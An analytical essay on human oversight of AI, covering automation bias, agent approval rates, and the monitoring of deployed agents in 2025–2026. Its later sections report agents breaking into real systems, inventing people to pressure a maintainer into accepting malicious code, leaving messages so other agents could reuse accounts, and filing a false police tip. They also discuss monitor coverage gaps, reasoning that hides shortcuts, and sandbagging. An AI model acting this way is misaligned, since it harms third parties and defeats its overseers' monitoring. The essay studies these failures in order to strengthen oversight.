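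The 1940 controllers, with Park's orders and daily practice, decided in about a minute. A 19-minute decision would have used almost all their warning time. The AI's advantage might shrink if experienced crews had standing instructions and familiar problems, but the trials did not test this.

The published accounts also do not give the share of invalid AI options that battle managers caught or the number of good ones they rejected, which are the results that matter most for oversight. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the AI's plans "80% solutions" and said that working with them had increased her trust. Greater trust is useful if the AI is reliable, but it may also lead people to check the AI's work less.

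The Air Force continued the experiments in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions in a related trial in July, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covered another DASH trial in September. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes a mixed Air Force and Space Force crew using competing companies' tools through one government-owned program, but gives no figures for speed or errors. Ohlund plans to move on to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where a valid option will be harder to define.

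### When people catch AI errors

Medicine offers better evidence about checking, because researchers can insert known errors and see what doctors do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups, and both groups diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

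Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 85 per cent, and those with faulty advice averaged 73 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the faulty advice did harm only in the three cases where it appeared, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The doctors had the expertise to judge the advice and knew about AI's limitations, but the faulty advice still lowered their scores. The sample was small, and the faulty advice appeared in half of the cases, probably far more often than it would with a good system. Rarer errors could be even harder to notice.

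In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment on the design of checking tasks, in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. Requiring some participants to correct any error they reported made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting one took less work. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect.

Participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors, but the researchers could not assign scepticism at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they worked. The result on corrections is firmer. An organisation can apply it by letting a reviewer report a suspicious output with one click and having someone else correct it.

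Oversight can also work well. In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their breast scans read with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and it marked suspicious areas for them. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. False alarms rose only from 1.4 to 1.5 per cent, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings.

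These radiologists had an advantage over the doctors in Pakistan because they could compare the AI's marks with the scan itself. They also read scans for a living, and the software directed their attention to the cases where it was most useful. But the trial measured the whole arrangement, so it does not show how often the radiologists corrected the AI or how often the AI corrected them.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt where the AI was better. Someone who is worse than the AI at a task will often struggle to tell which of its answers are wrong.

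Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills people need to check it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies in Poland before and after clinics introduced AI that highlights growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall. Clinics can schedule regular examinations without AI to keep their doctors in practice.

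### How often people approve an agent's requests

An AI agent that works on a computer often asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. This puts a human in the loop, but people usually say yes. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of permission requests.

A 93 per cent approval rate could result from either careful or careless checking. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of which are harmful. A user who approves 93 per cent refuses 70, and those 70 could include all the harmful requests or none of them. Most requests are probably harmless, and users also refuse some because they have changed their minds about the task. To measure oversight, a company would have to include requests it knows are harmful, in a safe test environment, and count how many of them users refuse.

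As they gain experience, many users move from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

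This change could improve oversight if people pay more attention to a few important moments than to hundreds of routine questions. It could also reflect longer and harder tasks, which give users more reasons to interrupt. Users interrupt after the agent has started acting, which may be too late to prevent an action they cannot undo.

### What an overseer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework by researchers in computer science, psychology, law and other fields, offers a way to find out why oversight fails. It measures oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Under the framework, a person's presence is not enough, and oversight must meet five conditions, which the paper illustrates with an example from air traffic control.

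- **Available information.** Radar lets controllers check the AI's predictions.
- **Detection.** Colours, flashing symbols and sounds draw attention to a possible collision.
- **Interpretation.** Controllers know the local airspace, the weather and the aircraft well enough to judge whether an alert is genuine.
- **Ability to act.** Controllers and their supervisors have the authority and skill to override the AI's advice or switch off a faulty tool.
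- **A feasible response.** There must still be time and airspace to send an aircraft another way, because nobody can pause it in flight.

People supervising AI can fail for different reasons. The doctors in Pakistan had the information and authority they needed but often misjudged the AI's advice. The people who checked the Iranian target reportedly had the authority to stop the strike, but perhaps not the information. A user watching a fast agent may understand exactly what it is doing but not have time to stop it. More training would help the doctors much more than the others.

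The framework also divides oversight by timescale. An air traffic controller works in real time, with AI that predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead. Engineers and experienced controllers work more slowly and look for patterns across many flights. They need records of the AI's intermediate steps, such as the wind speeds it assumed, to find out why a prediction was wrong. Compliance staff check whether the organisation follows the rules.

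Park's revised instructions in 1940 came too late for one raid but changed the response to the next. Similarly, much of the improvement in an AI system may come from people who study its errors later, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act concentrates on the person who oversees the system in use.

Adding overseers can create new problems. When the researchers applied their framework to an AI system that assesses job applicants, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The same thing could happen between controllers and supervisors in air traffic control. The AI Act's two-person rule for identifying faces needs a safeguard against this, such as hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second.

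No one has tested the framework in a controlled experiment. Its developers applied it to four kinds of work and found that it exposed unclear responsibilities, which shows that it is useful for planning but not that it reduces harm. They accept that people may be unable to oversee groups of interacting AI agents in real time. Limits on such groups may need to be in place before the agents are switched on.

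### Does better prediction make people more valuable?

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that military AI will make people more important. Avi Goldfarb is an economist, and Jon Lindsay also wrote the account of British air defence in 1940 as a well-constrained problem. They treat machine learning as a way to lower the cost of prediction, which means using existing data to fill in missing information. A decision also needs good data, someone to act and judgement about which outcomes matter. When one ingredient of a product becomes cheaper, demand for the others tends to rise, so cheaper prediction should make data and judgement more valuable.

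They expect automation to succeed only under certain conditions.

| | Clear judgement about goals | Difficult judgement about goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | Automate the decision | People and machines work together |
| **Poor data** | Automation is premature | Leave the decision to people |

The flying bombs of 1944 belong in the top left of this table, since they flew predictably and everyone wanted to shoot them down. The AI that recommended infrared weapons in cloud belongs in the bottom left, because its goal was clear but it lacked or didn't use the data it needed.

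The third DASH trial is compatible with Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory, even though people produced valid plans only half as often as the best AI. People had supplied the goals in the briefing, and a company had carefully prepared the data. The AI then worked out which plans would meet those goals, which is mostly prediction. The result is not strong support for the theory, however, and if researchers call every task that AI does well "prediction", no experiment could prove the theory wrong. Ohlund's planned problems without perfect answers would be a better test, especially if officers and AI had to choose between conflicting goals and independent judges compared their choices.

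The theory also leaves out how well people will exercise the judgement that has become so valuable. An organisation may need careful checking more than ever but get less of it, because its staff trust the AI, have too little time or are out of practice.

The opposing case is based on speed. Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the head of Britain's armed forces, warned in June 2026 that Britain would lose future wars if it failed to keep pace with AI, according to City AM's *UK defence chief*. Knighton was calling for faster adoption, not for the removal of people. But others could go further and argue that if deciding first gives a side the advantage, and people approve nearly everything anyway, then each approval adds delay and very little safety. The campaign group Drone Wars makes a similar observation in *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, warning that faster targeting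 reduces people to rubber-stamping, but it concludes that the military should not use AI in this way.

A simple calculation shows when checking is worth the delay. Let *e* be the share of the AI's proposals that are bad, *c* the share of bad ones that a person catches, and *f* the share of good ones that the person wrongly rejects. Checking pays when

*e* × *c* × *L* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *G* + *D*

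where *L* is the harm a bad proposal would do, *G* is the cost of rejecting a good one, and *D* is the cost of the delay for each proposal.

Suppose a person reviewing an AI's proposals catches 80 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the good ones. If 70 per cent of the proposals are good, the person stops 24 bad ones and rejects 7 good ones out of every 100. If 97 per cent are good, the person stops only 2.4 bad ones and rejects 9.7 good ones. Even if the delay does no harm, checking is then worthwhile only if a bad proposal does at least four times as much harm as wrongly rejecting a good one.

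Better AI therefore strengthens the case for removing people from routine decisions. For example, most scans in the Swedish radiologists' AI group no longer had a second human reader, and the results improved. But a strike on a school is far more than four times as harmful as a missed chance to hit a military target that will still be there tomorrow. The balance changes again when a missile is about to hit a crowded ship, because refusing to fire may also kill people.

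The calculation also suggests that people who approve nearly everything may still contribute to safety. If 1 per cent of proposals are bad, a perfect checker would approve 99 per cent. But if the checker catches no bad proposals, *c* is zero and the delay has not improved safety. An army or company could then remove the checker, or provide the time and independent information that would raise *c*. It cannot choose sensibly between these options without measuring *c*, and neither the DASH reports nor the approval rates for coding agents include it.

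## Watching deployed AI systems, 2025–2026

By 2026 the largest AI developers monitored their own agents with chains that broadly resembled the Dowding system: records of what each agent did, programs that filtered the records, and people who could end a run. The developers had also published enough about their failures to show which steps were slow.

### What the logs contain

The basic record is a transcript of the instructions an AI system received, the actions it took and, usually, the reasoning it wrote along the way. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes two groups of safeguards for agents working inside the company. Asynchronous monitoring checks transcripts after the agent has acted. Blocking interventions prevent an action, and include classifiers (programs that sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable), reviews of proposed code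 changes, and sandboxes (sealed environments where an agent can run code without reaching other systems).

A transcript is useful only if a monitor reads it. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated that 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from agents using OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for internal monitoring. The system did not cover the other 6 to 25 per cent, just as Chain Home could not detect aircraft below 1,000 feet. If a monitor caught 90 per cent of the bad sessions it read, and bad sessions were spread evenly over the traffic, OpenAI would catch between 68 and 85 per cent of all bad sessions.

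*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological weapons, which it had not noticed earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another case from the same Anthropic disclosure, in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. A monitor that isn't running looks the same as one that has found nothing. Engineers can check that a monitor is working by regularly feeding it sessions they know are bad. NORAD's constant test messages reporting zero missiles served a similar purpose.

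Companies also monitor their customers, but privacy limits what they keep on record. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a service for businesses that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. The monitor has to detect a problem as it happens, because no sessions are stored for investigators to search later. Investigators found several of the 2026 incidents only by searching stored sessions.

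### Sorting the alerts

In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet by mistake. It found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered in August while assembling material for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth case, from January.

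Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed on 9.2 million, or 1.9 per cent. Claude read those in a second stage, which found the same four cases and no others as severe. People could not have read that many transcripts in a useful time. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 77,000 hours, or 38 working years.

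The result is reassuring about severe cases if both stages could recognise one. The first stage would have dropped any transcript that showed no signs of internet access. In the second stage, a Claude model judged the conduct of Claude models, so it may have shared a blind spot with them.

This kind of filtering is difficult when bad sessions are rare, even with a good monitor. Suppose that ten sessions in a million are bad, and that a monitor detects 90 per cent of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would raise 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewers would open more than 1,100 alerts for every bad session they found, and at five minutes per alert, the whole batch would take 834 hours.

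If *b* is the share of sessions that are bad, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is tiny, *f* matters far more to the reviewers than *d*. In this example, raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 per cent adds one true alert, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent removes 9,000 false ones. A second monitor with the same rates, checking the first monitor's alerts, would reduce the 10,000 false alerts to about 100 if its errors were independent of the first's. It would also miss about one more of the ten bad sessions, and it could not recover the one the first monitor missed.

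Sorting also means grouping related alerts, as the filterers did when they turned plots into tracks. In one British test, investigators counted 19 improper actions by AI agents, then found that most came from a single line of activity by one agent. An agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A reviewer who read each session separately could easily have missed the connection.

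### Who can act, and how fast

The quickest response is automatic and involves people only afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This suits tests, where wrongly stopping a task does little harm, but a false alarm that ended a customer's half-finished work would do more.

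Having people approve actions in advance is impractical for large numbers of agents unless something filters the actions first. If 10,000 agents each act once a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to review an action, 5,000 reviewers have to work at a time. Covering nights and weekends with 40-hour weeks would take about 21,000 staff. If a monitor sends only one action in a thousand to people, they receive ten a minute, and five reviewers at a time are enough.

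Those five have no spare capacity, so any burst of alerts forms a queue, as happened in the filter room in 1940. The other 9,990 actions a minute go ahead without anyone seeing them, so the monitor alone clears nearly everything the agents do.

Responding to an alert can take much longer than detecting the problem. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, quotes times from an OpenAI report on an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that, long enough for an agent acting once a minute to take another 150 actions. Faster detection would have saved at most 15 minutes. The times alone do not show whether staff were deciding, investigating or searching for someone with the authority to stop the run.

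A different team handles customers who misuse the AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, from fraud to cyberattacks, that the company's threat intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The team shared what it learned with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. This work resembles policing more than air defence, because the investigators have a human suspect.

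### The British test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the best-documented incident of the year. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

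In ten of the runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. If each run used a single model, such actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

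These actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The monitor detected only the unusual traffic, and the people who investigated found the rest, including an attack on a software project. Detection took between two and three and a half days from the first action. Staff began their review within minutes of the alert, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

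AISI accepted that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and began to introduce such monitoring. It also acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. That access had been reasonable for weaker agents but needed revising as the threat changed, just as the fighters' zone around London had to move inland whenever bombers got faster.

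The rate of ten runs in 122 is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the agents were working without their usual safeguards and faulty instructions had led some of them to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI could not establish to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. But some of them behaved the same way when they did have a legitimate route, so the faulty instructions are only part of the explanation.

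### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, a week before the British incident began, it reached a page on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

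The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the action. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* confirms the date. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. In a statement, they called on technology companies to do everything necessary to stop their systems giving false information to law enforcement. Because the spam filter kept the tip from detectives, it prevented any harm to the investigation but also made the police less likely to discover the problem themselves.

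Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met an obstacle and found a way past it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It withheld the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

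| Stage | AISI test | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 25 to 28 July | 18 July |
| Detection | Morning of 28 July; exact time not given in AISI's summary | Date not given in press reports |
| Decision | Review began within minutes; time of the decision to stop not given | Date not given in press reports |
| Response | All runs stopped within an hour of the alert | Live internet access suspended for internal evaluations; date not given in press reports |
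| Notification | GitHub, which hosts the software project, told before AISI published its report; date not given | Police told on 7 October; public report on 9 October |

AISI published its report on 4 August, according to Hyrax's *The AISI Mythos 5 Incident* (2026), so the public learned of that incident within a week of the alert. The missing dates for Philadelphia make it impossible to say what went wrong there. If Anthropic found the tip on 6 October, its monitoring was slow but its notification was prompt, and if it found the tip in July, the reverse is true. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which remedy to ask for.

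In both incidents the last barrier came from a third party, a volunteer who rejected suspicious code in one and a website's spam filter in the other. But in one of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, 15 real systems installed a harmful software package that was available for about an hour. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found transcripts suggesting internet access, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

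### When training changes the evidence

Correcting a problem that an AI monitor finds can make later problems harder to detect. Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and the training that shapes the model's actions also shapes this reasoning. Chain Home had blind spots, but detecting one bomber did not make the next one harder to see.

Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts, which are ways of getting a good score without doing the task as intended, and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. Its developers then penalise any reasoning that mentions a shortcut. If the model still takes 100 shortcuts but mentions only 60, a monitor that reads the reasoning finds a third fewer, even though the model is behaving no better. The number of unmentioned shortcuts has risen from 10 to 40.

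Developers can reduce this risk by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, but they must then leave some bad reasoning alone to keep it visible. They may also fail to keep grading separate from the reasoning. Mowshowitz's list of disclosures in Anthropic's August report includes reasoning exposed to grading pressure "quite a lot".

A monitor can also miss bad behaviour when no single action looks wrong. For example, a model might deliberately do slightly worse work across many tasks. Anthropic calls this risk "diffuse sandbagging" in its August report and assesses it separately from other reversible threats.

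Programmers often abandon a solution or report an obstacle for good reasons, so a transcript of poor work may look like a transcript of a hard task. To tell them apart, a tester has to compare results across two large groups of tasks. Suppose a model completes 50 per cent of tasks in one kind of work and 40 per cent in equally hard work of another kind. The tester would need roughly 390 independent tasks of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level. This calls for methods closer to those of the operational researchers who counted sorties after the battle than to those of a filter room, which was built to follow individual raids.

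The better scores that companies publish on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model behaves as intended, are ambiguous for a related reason. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game these tests. For now, misbehaviour usually leaves evidence that people can find if they look. Rein judges current systems to be relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour from human reviewers, and the break-ins of 2026 left extensive traces in logs and written reasoning.

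### What outside reviewers could see

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". For most reversible harms from agents inside the company, it considered its safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment was known or appeared only in certain contexts. It considered prevention only "somewhat likely" if a model had pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about.

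Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to the safeguards and the models' training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

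This verdict is more worrying than the word "low" implies, because capabilities are growing quickly. A defence that works because the raiders are slow will fail against faster ones unless somebody improves it. The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged a description of the monitoring without testing it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither.

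On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company computers and desks. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic would have no veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis. A separate agreement, initially for eight weeks, covers METR's investigation of the break-ins. Anthropic itself had found two recurring faults in them: Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

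Even when reviewers get better access, readers may not see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are.

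### Who sees across companies

Evidence of an incident is often spread across several organisations. During 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them. OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face could see an intruder and OpenAI had the intruder's transcripts, but nobody had connected the two. Radar stations had the same difficulty in 1937, when they reported one aircraft in two places, and the filter room was introduced to solve it.

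METR has come closest to providing a cross-company picture. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report was a pilot that covered four weeks, and the companies participated. METR has since worked on separate reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic, and AISI intends to involve it in a review of the July incident. This small organisation may therefore know more about these failures than any government, but its work depends on the companies' consent.

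Public incident databases do not need such consent. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which filters and publishes submissions from the public. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, regard such databases as a good first step, but find that they often lack the details needed to learn from an incident and have little support from industry or government. The databases can also only record incidents that someone knows about. The Philadelphia tip could hardly have reached one before October, since the police did not know about it either.

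Abraham, Chen and colleagues, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, measured the weakness in a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They divided the history of a type of AI incident into six phases, as epidemiologists do with an outbreak. For self-driving cars, they compared the phases inferred from the AI Incident Database with those from reports that companies must file in California. The two agreed at close to the level of chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.062. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

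*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. If two sources would agree half the time by luck, a kappa of 0.062 means they actually agree 53 per cent of the time.

This test covered one statistical method in one industry, and experts who read the same data found the boundaries between phases that the statistics had missed. The result supports using skilled filterers as well as better data. It also shows the value of compulsory reports, since without California's there would have been nothing to check the database against.

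### Reporting duties and outside audits

Wei and Heim found that, by November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI. China's rule mainly concerns illegal content. The European and Californian laws set the clearest deadlines for reporting safety incidents.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
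| EU AI Act, Article 55, in effect since August 2025 | Makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks | "Without undue delay"; an accompanying code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days in general, less for deaths and the gravest disruptions; the EU has postponed the main rules for these systems to December 2027 or later |

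California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can comply with the law and still report an incident months after it happened. If it discovered a January break-in in August, its report would not be due until late August or September. The law also defines a critical incident largely in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. The false tip in Philadelphia would probably not qualify, and neither would many near misses, although near misses may be the best warning of something worse.

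Reporting duties rely on companies to find incidents themselves. Outside groups could also audit whether companies follow their own safety policies, an idea much discussed in 2026. Cotra thinks such audits would be valuable but argues that talk of them is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She has a point about the hardest questions, but an auditor could already check simpler things, such as what share of agent traffic the monitors read and how long it takes to stop a run after an alert. METR's coverage estimate at OpenAI is an example.

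Jen Easterly, who headed the American cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, wants something closer to a national filter room. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026), she proposed a council in which technical leaders from the AI companies would meet intelligence and security officials every week. They would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, and write a classified assessment of the most dangerous plausible explanation. The assessment would go to one senior White House official who could order tests or convene an emergency response.

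Unlike incident databases, Easterly's proposal links the picture to somebody who can act on it. Abraham and colleagues concluded that even a reliable estimate of risk produces no action without institutions to respond. In their data on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), risk rose in March 2022 and stayed above its old level for 43 months. A weekly meeting could reveal that several companies' agents were failing in the same way, but it would be far too slow to stop a running agent.

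Britain has had a similar gap. *AI incident reporting*, an earlier paper by Shaffer Shane for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that the responsible government department lacked a central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. It recommended starting with failures in the government's own use of AI.

### The case against a single centre

The first objection is that one system cannot easily both encourage people to report mistakes and hold companies to account. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. People report their own mistakes more readily if they trust the recipient not to punish them, but holding companies to account requires a body that can punish them. Systems that try to do both are therefore rare. American aviation separates the two. Pilots and others can report safety problems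 confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. A White House council with emergency powers would be the opposite of NASA in this respect, and companies might tell it only what the law required.

A central file of AI incidents would describe unrepaired weaknesses in many organisations' systems, making it a valuable target for spies and criminals. It would also contain the kind of research information that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Classifying the file would protect it, but would also hide its lessons from smaller companies and from software maintainers like the one who refused the malicious code.

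A single centre can also become overloaded or pass one mistake on to everyone, as Dowding's critics said of his filter room. If every company sent 10,000 alerts for every nine bad sessions, a council would receive more than it could review. The companies would have to filter the alerts first, and the council would then depend on what they chose to pass on.

Several bodies can build a joint picture of incidents if they share what they know. Reports of pesticide poisoning in the United States come from farm workers, doctors, laboratories, poison centres and state governments, among others. AI incidents are likely to be scattered in the same way, which is a reason to have many places to report them. This leads to duplicate reports, and somebody still has to recognise when they describe the same event, since a platform may report an intruder where a developer reports a runaway agent.

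The case for centralising the authority to stop a system is much weaker than the case for centralising the shared picture. AISI could end its runs within an hour because the same organisation operated the agents, received the alert and controlled the machines. If its staff had needed permission from a national council, the agents would have kept working while the staff waited.
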